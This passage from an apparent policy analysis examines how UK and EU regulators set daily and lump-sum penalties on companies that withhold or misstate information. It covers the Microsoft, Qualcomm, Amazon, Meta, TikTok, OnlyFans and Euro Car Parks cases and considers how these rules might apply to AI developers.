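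The Act sets no daily maximum. Ofcom chooses an amount in pounds, and the only statutory ceiling applies to the lump sum and the daily penalty combined. If all $50 billion of the company's revenue qualified and there were no lump sum, Ofcom could in theory charge $83 million a day for 60 days before reaching the $5 billion ceiling. For an AI developer that only supplied a model to a social network, the £18 million ceiling would allow at most £300,000 a day over the same period.

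A daily penalty under the Online Safety Act runs until the company complies or until an earlier date set in Ofcom's decision, and Ofcom has usually set one. It limited the daily penalty to 60 days when the discussion board 4chan ignored two information notices, and did the same when two pornography companies, 8579 LLC (Ofcom, 2026) and AVS Group, left notices unanswered. The 60 days for AVS Group were 4 December 2025 to 1 February 2026 (Ofcom, *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance with the duty to prevent children*).

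Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, quotes the 4chan decision, in which Ofcom called the 60-day cap "appropriate and proportionate to the nature of the breach". That does not explain why Ofcom chose 60 days rather than 30 or 300. The penalty would also have ended early if Ofcom had finished its investigation into 4chan's risk assessment. This condition is easier to understand, since Ofcom would then have had less use for the information it had requested. The penalty ran for the full 60 days and came to £6,000.

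The Act does not require any such limit. When Ofcom fined 8579 LLC for having no age checks, it threatened a further £1,000 a day and announced no end date. A limit makes some sense where a company seems unlikely ever to pay, because a longer penalty would only increase an uncollected debt. That reasoning is much weaker for a large company with assets in the UK.

Ofcom also has to set the maximum daily penalty before it knows how long the company will keep refusing, because Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* prevents the final decision from imposing a higher or longer daily penalty than the provisional notice proposed. In the 4chan case, Ofcom's *4chan Provisional Decision Letter 1* (2025) proposed the same £100 daily rate that appeared in the final decision.

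After the 60 days, Ofcom largely has to start again. The Act provides a separate lump-sum penalty for disobeying a confirmation decision, but section 139 rules it out if Ofcom has already imposed a daily penalty for the same failure. Ofcom can send a new provisional notice about the continuing failure, wait for the company's response and issue another decision. It can also ask a court for an injunction, or for an order requiring other businesses to stop serving the company.

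An end date makes a daily penalty much more like a lump sum. A company that has decided never to answer can work out the full cost on the first day. At the CMA's maximum rate, a penalty that ended after 60 days would cost the $50 billion company $411 million. From day 61, the company would be under no more pressure to answer than if it had paid a lump sum of that size.

### Microsoft and the European Commission

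European Union competition law also sets a 5 percent daily limit. Under Article 24 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to obey certain decisions, including those requiring it to supply "complete and correct" information. The Commission sets the daily rate in advance, and in Microsoft's case it fixed the final amount owed after the company had changed its conduct.

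In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position and ordered it to disclose, at a reasonable price, the technical documentation that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. The documents were for Microsoft's competitors, so this was different from a regulator's demand for information. In some ways it is closer to a dispute about access to an AI model, because Microsoft had to open up its technology to outsiders and the argument was largely about the terms.

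The European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and then imposed a penalty of €280.5 million (Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Loses Appeal of EU Fine*, 2012), the latter in mid-2006 (Silicon UK's *EU Court Upholds Huge Microsoft Antitrust Fine*). On 12 July that year, the Commission also warned that Microsoft could owe €3 million a day from 31 July if it still failed to provide complete documentation or to offer it on reasonable terms (Crowell & Moring's *Record Fine (EUR 899 million) Imposed on Microsoft Today*).

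Microsoft went on charging too much, and in February 2008 the Commission fixed a further penalty of €899 million. Agence Europe's *Commission imposes penalty payments on Microsoft* (2008) reports that this covered the period from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007, an average of about €1.84 million a day over 488 days. At the full €3 million a day from 31 July 2006, the penalty would have been more than €1.3 billion.

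The EU's General Court upheld the penalty in June 2012 but reduced it to €860 million because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of some open source products until 17 September 2007 (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). This was the court's first ruling on a penalty payment for defying an antitrust prohibition (European Commission, 2012).

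The law firm King & Wood Mallesons reports that after the 2008 decision Microsoft met all the requirements of the original order and made the information available free of charge. But Microsoft had already lowered its prices in October 2007, nearly 15 months after the threat of a €3 million daily penalty took effect and about five weeks after it lost its court challenge to the 2004 decision. The timing suggests that the defeat in court mattered at least as much as the daily penalty. While the challenge was pending, Microsoft could still hope that the order would be overturned.

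### Qualcomm's unanswered questions

The chipmaker Qualcomm gave in much sooner. The Commission suspected it of selling chips below cost between 2009 and 2011 to drive out a British rival, Icera. Qualcomm had answered several earlier requests for information, but when it received another on 30 January 2017, with a deadline of 27 February, it asked the Commission to withdraw or narrow the request.

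On 31 March the Commission issued a binding decision that set new deadlines in May and a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay beyond them. Qualcomm asked for more time and eventually got until 16 June for most questions and 30 June for the rest. It met both dates, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2019), so it does not seem to have owed any penalty for a refusal of about four months.

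A penalty of €580,000 a day would be the 5 percent maximum for a company with annual revenue of about €4.2 billion. Qualcomm was much larger, so its maximum was much higher. Still, refusing would soon have cost Qualcomm more than answering. IndustryWeek's *Qualcomm Loses Bid to Stall $664,000 Daily Fines in EU Battle* reports Qualcomm's estimate that gathering the information would cost at least €3 million and take thousands of hours of work by 50 staff and 16 outside advisers. At €580,000 a day, the penalties would have exceeded €3 million by the sixth day.

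Qualcomm was also challenging the decision in court. It asked for a suspension on 13 June, and the court refused on 12 July. If Qualcomm had withheld the data while it waited for that ruling, it could have owed about €15 million in daily penalties. NDTV's *Qualcomm Loses Court Bid Against EU Antitrust Regulators' Demand for Data* reports that Qualcomm handed over the data to avoid the daily penalty.

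The General Court rejected the challenge in April 2019. It held that information is "necessary" if the Commission can reasonably suppose that it will help establish whether an infringement took place. It also held that the Commission could keep asking questions after sending formal charges, as long as the company had a chance to comment on anything new.

The Qualcomm case is probably the best evidence that a daily penalty can make a large technology company answer a regulator. But it is only one case, and Qualcomm's stated objections were about the scope of the request and the work involved. A company that expected its answers to cost it billions might well have kept refusing despite a penalty of €580,000 a day.

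### Partial answers

Whether a token reply can stop a daily penalty depends partly on the wording of the law. Under section 90, the CMA's daily penalty stops on the day the company "first complies", but the section doesn't specify how complete a reply has to be. The rule for breaches of consumer law directions is clearer because the penalty stops only when the company has complied fully. The European wording, "complete and correct", also leaves less room for argument.

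The CMA does not intend to accept token replies. Its policy gives a hypothetical example of a company that skips many questions, gives one-word answers to others and puts its market share at "around 20%", although a recent board presentation put it at 42%. The CMA would consider a daily penalty until the answers were complete, adequate and accurate. In the example, the CMA can tell that the figure is wrong because competitors' replies point to a share close to 40%. A regulator asking about an unreleased AI model would have no competitors' figures to check the developer's answers against.

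Even when a reply is plainly incomplete, the daily rate is difficult to set. Suppose a company has answered 29 of 30 questions. If it still owes the full daily amount, it had no financial reason to answer any of the 29 before the last one was ready. But if the rate falls in proportion with each answer, the company can withhold the one damaging document for a thirtieth of the full daily amount. A regulator could partly avoid this by putting its most important question in a separate notice with its own penalty.

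The Qualcomm case shows how long it can take to settle whether an answer is complete. On 17 July 2017, after Qualcomm had sent its last replies, Fortune's *Qualcomm Is Facing a Major Fine in Europe* (2017) still described it as facing the daily fine. The Commission sent follow-up questions the next day, in September and November, and twice in 2018. Some of these may have been ordinary requests for clarification, but each exchange took time, and a company that wanted to delay could deliberately give answers that needed many follow-ups.

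Regulators can also give some credit for late answers. Itai Tech, which Ofcom fined under the Online Safety Act, supplied the requested information after the deadline. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* suggests that its cooperation still helped to reduce the fine, although Ofcom counted the lateness against the company. Some discount is reasonable, because otherwise a company that had missed a deadline would have less reason to start cooperating, but a larger discount also reduces the financial penalty for being late.

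### The free first months

Neither the CMA nor Ofcom can impose a daily penalty for the period before it takes a formal step against the company. A 46-day gap before that step, as in the Euro Car Parks case, would save the company with $50 billion in annual turnover $315 million at the CMA's maximum rate.

The gap is longer under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) dates the first notice to 14 April 2025 and the decision to 13 October. The daily penalty could begin only on 14 October, six months after Ofcom first asked for the document. In that time, a developer could release a new AI model and sell it for months.

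The lump sum can make up for some of this, because in setting it the CMA counts the duration of the breach from the day it began. But the maximum lump sum equals only 73 days of the maximum daily penalty. If the CMA takes more than 73 days to serve a provisional notice, even the maximum lump sum is less than the maximum daily penalty would have added up to from the deadline. Ofcom can make up for more, since its lump sum for a provider can reach the full 10 percent ceiling.

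There is good reason to make the regulator give a warning first, because a notice may have gone astray or the company may honestly believe that it has complied. It would be harsh to tell the company months later that it had been incurring penalties of millions of pounds a day. The CMA can shorten the penalty-free period by acting faster, because section 90 does not require it to wait before serving a provisional notice. Ofcom has less scope to do so, because its daily penalties cannot start until it has heard from the company and reached a final decision.

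The Commission handled the problem differently in the Qualcomm case by setting the daily rate in the same decision as the binding deadline. Qualcomm knew in advance when the charge would start and how much it would be, and the Commission did not need another decision to start it. The earliest day on which Qualcomm could have owed anything still came 138 days after the first request, partly because Qualcomm had asked for extra time.

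## How regulators set the amount

The statutory maximum leaves a regulator wide discretion over the amount. If a company with $50 billion of turnover ignores a competition or consumer notice, the CMA can set a lump sum of anything up to $500 million. The CMA must publish a policy on how it chooses the amount, and it has two that work differently. One took effect in January 2025 and covers competition, merger, markets and digital markets cases. The other is a chapter of its direct consumer enforcement guidance and covers consumer cases, including Euro Car Parks. Ofcom uses a single set of guidelines for nearly every law it enforces.

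### Whether to fine at all

Under its competition and merger policy, the CMA first decides whether to penalise a failure at all. It is more likely to do so if the failure harmed its investigation or could have done so, if the company had failed before or tried to gain an advantage, or if the company is still refusing to comply and a penalty might persuade it to. The CMA is also less likely to excuse a failure if it showed the company a draft of the notice or considered the company's comments when setting the deadline.

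The CMA does not penalise every failure to comply. In one of the policy's hypothetical examples, a company misses a deadline through an administrative error. Its chief executive apologises and promises most of the information that day and the rest the next. The CMA might not fine the company, but could count the lapse against it if it failed to comply again.

In another example, a hotel manager gets three weeks to answer instead of one because the hotel is preparing for its most lucrative conference of the year. The manager leaves the job to an IT expert, who is off sick for two weeks, and the hotel misses the deadline. The CMA would fine the hotel, mainly because the manager must have foreseen the problem and didn't mention it.

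### What counts as a reasonable excuse

The CMA cannot fine a company that had a reasonable excuse for not complying. The legislation does not define "reasonable excuse", so companies have to rely on the CMA's policies and on case law. Under its policy, the CMA tests excuses objectively, citing the Competition Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Electro Rent Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2019), a case about breach of a merger order.

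Electro Rent, which rents out electronic testing equipment, bought a competitor in January 2017. While the CMA investigated the merger, it ordered the companies not to dispose of assets outside the ordinary course of business without its written consent. By March 2018 the CMA was considering whether to make Electro Rent sell its UK business, including the lease on its only UK premises.

On 15 March the chief executive, Nigel Brown, phoned the monitoring trustee, an outside professional who checked compliance on the CMA's behalf. Brown said the company wanted to end the lease, and the trustee indicated that this seemed fine. Brown gave notice to the landlord the next day. He thought the lease required 12 months' notice, but it required six, as the letter to the landlord correctly stated. The CMA found out four weeks later and fined the company £100,000.

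The Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the fine on Electro Rent, which had argued that it believed it was complying and had consulted the person it was supposed to consult. The tribunal asked what a reasonable person would have believed, and treated the company's commercial reasons for leaving the premises as irrelevant. It thought a reasonable person would have consulted the CMA first, or at least obtained a considered opinion from the company's lawyers.

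The company also argued that the penalty was quasi-criminal, so it should have the benefit of any doubt about its excuse. The tribunal did not decide this point because it had no doubt about the excuse. A company facing a fine thousands of times larger would presumably make the same argument.

The ruling was strict partly because the order was meant to prevent anything that might prejudice the investigation. An information notice usually asks for specific things by a specific date, so a company is less likely to be honestly confused about whether it has complied. If a question is ambiguous, the safest course is probably to ask the CMA before acting on a convenient interpretation, as it was for Electro Rent.

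The CMA's consumer guidance gives examples of excuses that might succeed, including a serious IT failure that the company could not have foreseen, an obvious typing error, and a staff mistake that the company reports before the CMA relies on the answer. The death or incapacity of a key official may excuse a small business, but a larger company should have contingency plans. The CMA is unlikely to excuse a company because its senior managers signed off the reply late, or because it asked for an extension and was refused. It will never accept a non-disclosure agreement as an excuse for not answering.

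Foreign law is the excuse that matters most for an American AI developer. The CMA will ordinarily accept it if a foreign law expressly prohibits the company from complying and the company can't feasibly avoid the conflict, for example by redacting documents or limiting who sees them. It considers weaker restrictions case by case and warns companies not to assume that these will be enough.

If a UK regulator with compulsory powers over AI models took the same approach as the CMA, a request like the White House's in September 2026 would probably not excuse a developer by itself. A US statute that banned sharing the model would be a much stronger excuse. Even then, the regulator might ask whether it could test the model on the developer's premises without taking anything away. A binding order from a US agency would be the hardest case, because the CMA's policy does not make clear whether such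 an order counts as an "express legislative barrier".

### From seriousness to a figure

If the company has no reasonable excuse, the CMA chooses an amount by considering how serious the failure was and how large a penalty it needs to deter that company and others. Its competition and merger policy contains no formula or starting percentage.

The CMA can fine a company for an intentional or negligent failure to comply, but it treats intention as an aggravating factor. A failure is intentional if the company must have been aware that its conduct would lead to non-compliance, and negligent if it ought to have known. Other aggravating factors are a long delay, attempts to conceal the failure, poor internal controls, and carrying on after the CMA has raised a concern.

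The CMA treats a failure as more serious if it significantly affected the investigation or risked doing so. A company therefore cannot rely on showing that the missing document turned out to be unimportant. The CMA also considers any advantage the company gained or might reasonably have expected to gain, including the money it saved by not answering.

A company can reduce its fine by reporting the failure promptly, correcting it quickly and retraining its staff. Cooperation can also reduce the fine, but only if the company does more than meet the CMA's deadlines.

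The company's size and its financial and administrative resources matter mainly for deterrence. The CMA says that a penalty should exceed the company's likely gain by "a material amount", because a penalty that only cancels the gain is not enough to deter. This goes further than Macrory's principle of eliminating the gain. Finally, the CMA checks that the penalty is proportionate to the nature and impact of the failure and to the company's size and resources.

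The policy's examples indicate how severe a penalty would be but do not give amounts. The hotel would face a "moderate to significant" penalty. In a worse case, where a director refuses to open a filing cabinet during a surprise inspection and falsely claims that the contents are personal, the CMA would probably impose a "very significant" fixed penalty on both the company and the director. Even the example of a company that breaks a merger order, which gives the company's turnover as £10 million, does not give the size of the fine.

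The CMA can also count the same obstruction as an aggravating factor when it fines the company for an underlying breach of competition law. This makes hiding evidence somewhat less attractive than it would be under the 1 percent ceiling alone, but only if the CMA can still prove the breach.

### Ofcom's guidelines

Ofcom's *Penalty guidelines* (2017) are older than the Online Safety Act but apply to penalties under it. They have no specific provisions on information notices, so Ofcom starts from the same list of factors whether a company has ignored a notice or overcharged its customers. The list is much like the CMA's and includes seriousness, duration, harm, gain, the involvement of senior managers, previous breaches and cooperation. Ofcom does not use a numerical starting point either.

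Ofcom wants managers to recognise that breaking the law is no more profitable than complying with it, but it does not always estimate how much a company gained from the breach, and an estimate does not limit the penalty. The CMA's policy, by contrast, gives a benchmark, since the fine should be materially larger than the likely gain. A company may be able to calculate its own gain and so roughly what the CMA should fine it, but the CMA will often have to guess the gain because it has not seen the information the company is withholding.

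Ofcom also rejects a direct proportional link between turnover and the penalty. A large company may pay more in pounds while a small one pays a larger share of its turnover. Past fines set no upper limit, and Ofcom can impose higher fines if it thinks earlier ones were too low to deter. The CMA says that its past decisions do not bind it, but that it should take a broadly consistent approach.

Ofcom also gives discounts for settling, whereas the CMA does not expect to offer settlements for unanswered consumer notices. In investigations under Ofcom's general enforcement guidelines, a company that admits a breach can get up to 30 percent off the penalty if it starts settling before the provisional finding. The discount falls to at most 10 percent once the company has submitted written arguments against that finding.

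### The Euro Car Parks calculation

The July 2025 notice to Euro Car Parks asked for information that would help the CMA decide whether to use its consumer powers. The company supplied none of it by the September deadline. One of its excuses was that it believed the CMA's emails were fraudulent. It also complained that the CMA had addressed the notice to a director who was not involved in daily management, was rarely at the office and was abroad at the time. That director saw a letter from the CMA in early October but thought it was fraudulent too, partly because of the envelope's "unprofessional appearance".

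The CMA answered that the law allows it to serve a notice on any officer of a company, and Euro Car Parks eventually accepted this. The company was responsible for dealing with official post and covering for absent directors. Other companies that received similar notices had complied, and the fine was the first the CMA had imposed under its new powers.

The CMA's consumer method is more structured than its competition policy. It rates the seriousness of the failure from category 1 (the worst) to category 4, and the company's culpability as high, medium or low. Together these ratings produce a code from A to D, which guides how close to the statutory maximum the calculation starts. For Euro Car Parks, the CMA went through four steps:

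1. It put the failure in category 1 because the company had supplied nothing and had not engaged at all before the provisional notice. It rated culpability as high because the company had been reckless and several senior managers were involved. The resulting code was "High A", and the CMA started at 75 percent of the maximum. The parent company's turnover was £63.1 million in 2024, so the maximum was £630,934 and the starting point was about £473,200.
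2. It checked the turnover and profits of the company and its parent and made no adjustment, because the company could afford the amount and it would still be a meaningful deterrent.
3. It found two aggravating factors, the failure to ask for an extension and the lack of cooperation, but had already taken both into account in the starting point. It gave no discount for a clean record, since it had never sent the company a notice or investigated it before.
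4. It decided that the total was proportionate and rounded it to £473,000.

The fine was 0.75 percent of the parent's turnover, or just under three days' revenue. It equalled about ten days of the parent's average after-tax profit over three years.

The CMA did not explain why it chose 75 percent. Under its guidance, code A should lead to the upper part of the range for information failures, but the guidance gives no percentages. For breaches of consumer law itself, the guidance sets code A at 75 to 100 percent of the maximum starting point. If the same scale applies to information notices, the CMA gave Euro Car Parks the lowest starting point available under code A, the most serious code, so it could fine a company more heavily for lying or openly refusing to comply.

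The decision contains no estimate of what Euro Car Parks gained by not answering. Under the guidance, a penalty should materially exceed the gain, but the CMA looked mainly at what the company could afford. The CMA may have had little gain to estimate, since it had found no deliberate strategy and had not yet shown that there was any wrongdoing to hide.

The CMA's decision to drop the daily penalty saved the company more than the amount of the fine. The provisional notice had proposed setting both penalties at 75 percent of the maximum, which would have made the daily penalty £11,250. Over the 45 days between that notice and the company's last answers, the daily penalty would have come to about £506,000.

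In Euro Car Parks' appeal, the High Court can consider whether the amount was unreasonable as well as whether the company had an excuse. According to the CMA, the court refused an injunction on 11 February 2026 that would have prevented the company from being named. Lewis Silkin's *No Parking* (2026) reports that the appeal was still under way in July. By then the CMA had opened a consumer law investigation into the company's practices at petrol stations and its handling of customers' appeals.

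### What a very large company could predict

A company with $50 billion of turnover could use the consumer guidance to roughly forecast its penalty. The table below assumes that the percentage bands for breaches of consumer law also apply to unanswered notices. The Euro Car Parks figure is consistent with this assumption but does not prove it.

| Code | Seriousness and culpability | Share of the maximum | Starting point for the $50 billion company |
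|---|---|---|---|
| A | Category 1 with high or medium culpability, or category 2 with high | 75 to 100 percent | $375 million to $500 million |
| B | Category 1 with low culpability, category 2 with medium, or category 3 with high | 50 to 75 percent | $250 million to $375 million |
| C | Category 2 with low culpability, category 3 with medium, or category 4 with high | 25 to 50 percent | $125 million to $250 million |
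| D | Category 3 with low culpability, or category 4 with medium or low | up to 25 percent | up to $125 million |

If the company ignored a consumer notice as Euro Car Parks did, the calculation would start at $375 million. For an accidental and fairly minor failure, it could still start in the tens of millions.

The CMA probably would not impose such sums for a late reply. It says its proportionality check is a matter of judgement, so the check could reduce the starting point a great deal. The official leading the case decides on these fines, consulting two other senior officials where appropriate. For a breach of consumer law itself, a group of three decides unless the company settles. An official using the simpler procedure might well hesitate to impose the CMA's first nine-figure fine for an unanswered notice.

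The company could predict more confidently how the CMA would rank its conduct. Deliberate refusal, concealment and the involvement of senior managers all point to high culpability, and a company that sends no answer can expect the same rating. An isolated mistake by an employee points to low culpability. A well-advised company would therefore try to make a delay look like the result of a staff shortage, which suggests only medium culpability. This would fail if the CMA found evidence of a deliberate strategy, because the highest applicable rating counts, but that evidence would usually be inside the company.

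A company would find it much harder to forecast its fine in a competition or online safety case, because neither policy gives even a rough scale. It would know that the fine could be anywhere below the ceiling and would be higher for deliberate refusal than for a mistake. This uncertainty could help the regulator, since the company cannot easily budget for refusal. But it could also lead the company to ignore the ceiling and look at past fines instead.

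In a consumer case, if the CMA cannot find out a company's turnover, it can estimate the figure and set a penalty that it believes is below the percentage cap. To show that the penalty is too high, the company then has to produce evidence of its real turnover, so keeping its accounts private would not necessarily protect it.

### The pull of small precedents

A very large company would probably argue that its fine should resemble those imposed on smaller companies. This would help it more if the precedent is the amount of the fine rather than the percentage of turnover. The Euro Car Parks decision could support fining the $50 billion company either £473,000 (about $629,000) or 0.75 percent of its turnover ($375 million), which is about 600 times as much.

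The CMA's fine is better read as a percentage than as a cash amount, because the CMA set it as a share of the maximum, and Parliament tied that maximum to turnover so that fines would deter large companies too. Fines from before 2025 are an even weaker guide to what a large company should pay, because the CMA could not then impose a lump sum above £30,000 for an ignored notice. Ofcom's guidelines are more useful to the company. It cannot treat past fines as a limit under them, but it can argue that a smaller percentage would be enough to deter it, because Ofcom sees no direct proportional link between penalties and turnover.

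An appeal could reduce the penalty further. In the Electro Rent case, the CMA argued that the tribunal should ask whether a penalty was proportionate overall, and that examining in detail how it had applied its guidance was rarely worthwhile. That argument helps the CMA defend a penalty that looks modest, but if the penalty looks enormous, having followed each step of the guidance correctly may not be enough.

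For these reasons, the first fine on a very large company would probably be far more than £473,000 but well below 0.75 percent of turnover. If the CMA used a tenth of the Euro Car Parks percentage, the $50 billion company would pay $37.5 million. That is about 60 times the Euro Car Parks fine, but less than seven hours of the company's revenue.

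## What companies have been fined for withholding or misstating information

UK and EU regulators have imposed fines of between £5,000 and €110 million for withheld or false information. The table below lists the main fines, except the CMA's £473,000 fine on Euro Car Parks. For Online Safety Act cases, it shows each lump sum as a share of £18 million. This is the lowest maximum fine a provider can face, so the true share of the maximum may be smaller. A dash means the value is unknown.

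| Company | Power used | Failure | Lump sum | Daily amount | Share of the maximum | Supplied afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | UK merger notice, 2020 | 12 strategy documents late | £25,000 | none | 83 percent | yes |
| Amazon | Two UK merger notices, 2020 | Other documents late, after denying that some existed | £30,000 | none | 100 percent | yes |
| Facebook (Giphy) | UK merger order, 2021 | Incomplete compliance reports | £50 million, plus £500,000 for staff changes | none | about 1.6 percent | refused despite warnings |
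| TikTok | UK video-sharing rules, 2024 | Inaccurate data | £1.875 million | none | – | partly, months later |
| Fenix (OnlyFans) | UK video-sharing rules, 2025 | Inaccurate answers | £1.05 million | none | – | yes |
| 4chan | Online Safety Act | Two unanswered notices | £20,000 | £100 | 0.1 percent | not within 60 days |
| Im.ge | Online Safety Act | Unanswered notice | £20,000 | – | 0.1 percent | – |
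| Itai Tech | Online Safety Act | Late answer | £5,000 | – | 0.03 percent | yes |
| AVS | Online Safety Act | Unanswered notice | £50,000 | £300 | 0.3 percent | – |
| 8579 LLC | Online Safety Act | Unanswered notice | £50,000 | £250 | 0.3 percent | – |
| Youngtek | Online Safety Act | Late answer | £100,000 | none | 0.6 percent | yes |
| Provider of fapello.com | Online Safety Act | Unanswered notice | £30,000 | – | 0.2 percent | – |
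| Provider of Xgroovy | Online Safety Act | Unanswered notice | £30,000 | £200 | 0.2 percent | not before the fine |
| Facebook (WhatsApp) | EU merger rules, 2017 | Misleading answers | €110 million | none | about 22 percent | the truth emerged in 2016 |
| General Electric | EU merger rules, 2019 | Incorrect answer | €52 million | none | about 5 percent | yes |

### Amazon under the old cap

The CMA investigated Amazon's 2019 agreement to buy 16 percent of the food delivery company Deliveroo. The CMA's *Penalty Notice under section 110 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2020) describes how 189 documents arrived between a few days and more than two months late, each only after the CMA chased it.

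In one notice, the CMA asked Amazon for every email a senior executive had sent or received that contained certain keywords. Amazon supplied 157 documents, many of them calendar invitations. When the CMA queried this, Amazon searched other people's files and found another 142 documents within three working days. The CMA then asked specifically about the closure of Amazon's US restaurant delivery business, and Amazon replied that it could find nothing. Amazon produced the key email chain only after the CMA had questioned its executives at a hearing. The chain was missing from the executive's own files, but an assistant still had it.

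According to the CMA, that email went against Amazon's stated position and was central to judging whether Amazon might return to restaurant delivery in the UK. If the CMA had accepted the answer that no such documents existed, it would have decided the case without the email.

The CMA attributed Amazon's failures to a lack of care and did not find that the company had hidden anything on purpose. It called several of the failures flagrant and imposed fines of £25,000 and £30,000. The second fine was the maximum lump sum, so the CMA could not have imposed a larger one even if Amazon had deliberately destroyed the emails.

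The fines totalled £55,000. Amazon had net sales of $280.5 billion in 2019, so it took in that much about every eight seconds. The CMA listed Amazon's turnover, profits and net assets and concluded that the company had the resources to pay. Under the current ceiling of 1 percent of turnover, each fine could have been as high as $2.8 billion.

Even then, the CMA could have fined Amazon slightly more. It combined the failures under two of the notices into a single penalty because they concerned similar material, though a third maximum fine would have added little for a company of Amazon's size. It also chose not to fine Amazon for other lapses, such as leaving out the required explanations of how it had searched for documents. Before the CMA issued the notices, Amazon's lawyers had told it that a certain executive was irrelevant to the deal. That executive turned out to be one of the main people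 involved, and the mistake substantially delayed the start of the formal review.

The threat of delay seems to have worked better. The CMA considered "stopping the clock" on its own deadline for the case, but decided against it mainly because Amazon appeared to comply once it heard of the idea. The CMA also made Amazon provide a compliance statement with each later answer. On 3 August 2020 it decided on the fines, and it cleared the deal the next day.

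Other companies paid similar sums under the old cap. In 2017 the CMA fined the takeaway website Hungryhouse £20,000 for failing to supply documents during its merger with Just Eat. In 2019 it fined the guitar maker Fender £25,000 for concealing notebooks from inspectors, which was closer to the deliberate conduct that a cap should leave room to punish. The following year it fined Fender about £4.5 million for stopping online retailers from discounting its guitars, so the fine for hiding evidence was about half a percent of the fine for the breach.

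### Facebook's reports on Giphy

In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook (now Meta) about 900 times the total of Amazon's two fines, also for withholding information during a merger investigation. Facebook had bought Giphy, a library of short looping animations, in May 2020. The CMA ordered Facebook to keep the two businesses separate during the investigation and to report regularly on its compliance.

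Facebook narrowed what it reported on. It argued that the order was far too broad, since Giphy was a tiny part of the group, and asked the CMA to exempt most of its business. The CMA wanted more information before it would agree. Facebook challenged this in the Competition Appeal Tribunal and then the Court of Appeal, and lost both times. The CMA repeatedly warned Facebook that its incomplete reports breached the order.

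The order itself included the duty to report, so Facebook could be fined up to 5 percent of its revenue for breaking a merger order, rather than up to £30,000 for ignoring a notice. Its 2020 revenue was about $86 billion, so the maximum fine was about $4.3 billion. That maximum depended far more on the legal form of the demand than on the information Facebook was withholding.

The CMA fined Facebook £50 million for the incomplete reports and £500,000 for twice replacing the chief compliance officer without its consent. It justified the larger fine by finding that Facebook had deliberately refused to report everything required, the first time it had found a company doing so under such an order. The CMA also stressed that without full reports it could not check whether Facebook was keeping the businesses apart, or correct the problem if it was not. Facebook had continued to refuse even after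 losing in court.

Before it fined Facebook, the CMA's largest fine for breaching this kind of order was £325,000. That evidently did not constrain it, which suggests that a history of small fines will not protect the first very large company to refuse. But the Facebook fine was only about 0.08 percent of turnover, or seven hours' revenue, for a deliberate refusal that lasted months. At the same share, a company with $50 billion of revenue would pay about $40 million.

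In November 2021 the CMA separately ordered Meta to sell Giphy. Meta eventually sold it for $53 million, less than the earlier fine of roughly $70 million. In February 2022 the CMA fined Meta another £1.5 million, again for changing key staff without telling the regulator first.

### TikTok and OnlyFans correct themselves

Ofcom imposed its two largest information fines for inaccurate answers. Both were issued under the rules for video-sharing platforms that preceded the Online Safety Act, and in both cases Ofcom learned of the error from the company.

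In 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok for data about Family Pairing, a feature that lets parents link their account to a teenager's and control its settings. Ofcom wanted to publish figures on its use in a report to help parents compare platforms. TikTok answered in September and told Ofcom in December that the data was wrong. Ofcom had to leave the figures out of its report, and TikTok did not supply reliable data until the following March, and then only in part. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million, citing inadequate internal checks and the company's slowness in raising the problem. The fine would have been £2.5 million without a 25 percent discount for settling.

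Fenix International, the provider of OnlyFans, made a simpler mistake. It used software that estimates a person's age from their face. Because such estimates can be wrong by a few years, a platform that wants to exclude under-18s sets a higher "challenge age" and asks anyone who looks younger than that for further proof. Fenix told Ofcom in 2022 and again in 2023 that its challenge age was 23, when it was actually 20. Fenix learned of the error from its software supplier in January 2024 and told Ofcom later that month. Ofcom fined it £1.05 million in March 2025, after a 30 percent discount for settling.

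The fine was roughly 0.1 percent of Fenix's revenue of about $1.4 billion in its 2024 financial year. Ofcom had also investigated whether OnlyFans was doing enough to keep children away from pornography, but it closed that part of the case without a finding, so the fine was only for the inaccurate information Fenix had given.

A challenge age is a setting inside a company's system, like the threshold at which an AI model's safety filter blocks a request. Ofcom could not easily have found Fenix's true figure from outside, and even Fenix had it wrong for more than two years. An honest AI developer could make the same mistake about a model it has changed many times since its last internal test.

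Fining a company that reports its own mistake also weakens the incentive to report. Suppose Fenix had cared only about money and had expected Ofcom to have a 10 percent chance of discovering the error unaided. Reporting it cost Fenix £1.05 million, so staying silent would have had a lower expected cost unless the fine on discovery was above £10.5 million. No UK fine for a false answer has come close to that. Fenix had other reasons to be honest, including the criminal law on knowingly giving Ofcom false information, but the fines alone reward silence unless regulators greatly reduce them for companies that confess or punish concealment much more heavily.

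### Unanswered notices under the Online Safety Act

4chan was the first company Ofcom fined for ignoring notices under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom found two separate breaches, as BetaNews reports in *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply*, but imposed a single fine of £20,000, which the daily penalty raised to £26,000.

Ofcom later fined 4chan for breaking its safety duties, despite the company's silence. According to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), the decision dealt with age checks, the assessment of risks from illegal content and transparency. Unlike most evidence, a risk assessment is something the law requires the company to have, so if the company will not produce one, Ofcom can reasonably suspect that it does not exist.

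Most of the other companies run pornography sites, and Ofcom usually fined them for not answering a notice as well as for not having effective age checks.

| Company | Fine over information | Fine over age checks | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £5,000 | £50,000 | 10 percent |
| AVS | £50,000 | £1 million | 5 percent |
| 8579 LLC | £50,000 | £1.35 million | 4 percent |
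| Youngtek | £100,000 | £500,000 | 20 percent |
| Provider of fapello.com | £30,000 | £600,000 | 5 percent |
| Provider of Xgroovy | £30,000 | £700,000 | 4 percent |

Daily penalties make little difference. Ofcom set £300 a day for AVS, which would add £18,000 to its £50,000 fine over 60 days, and £250 a day for 8579 LLC, which would add £15,000 over the same period. Ofcom (2026) announced Xgroovy's daily penalty of £200 on 4 September, and MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026) gives 3 November as the penalty's last day, for a total of about £12,000.

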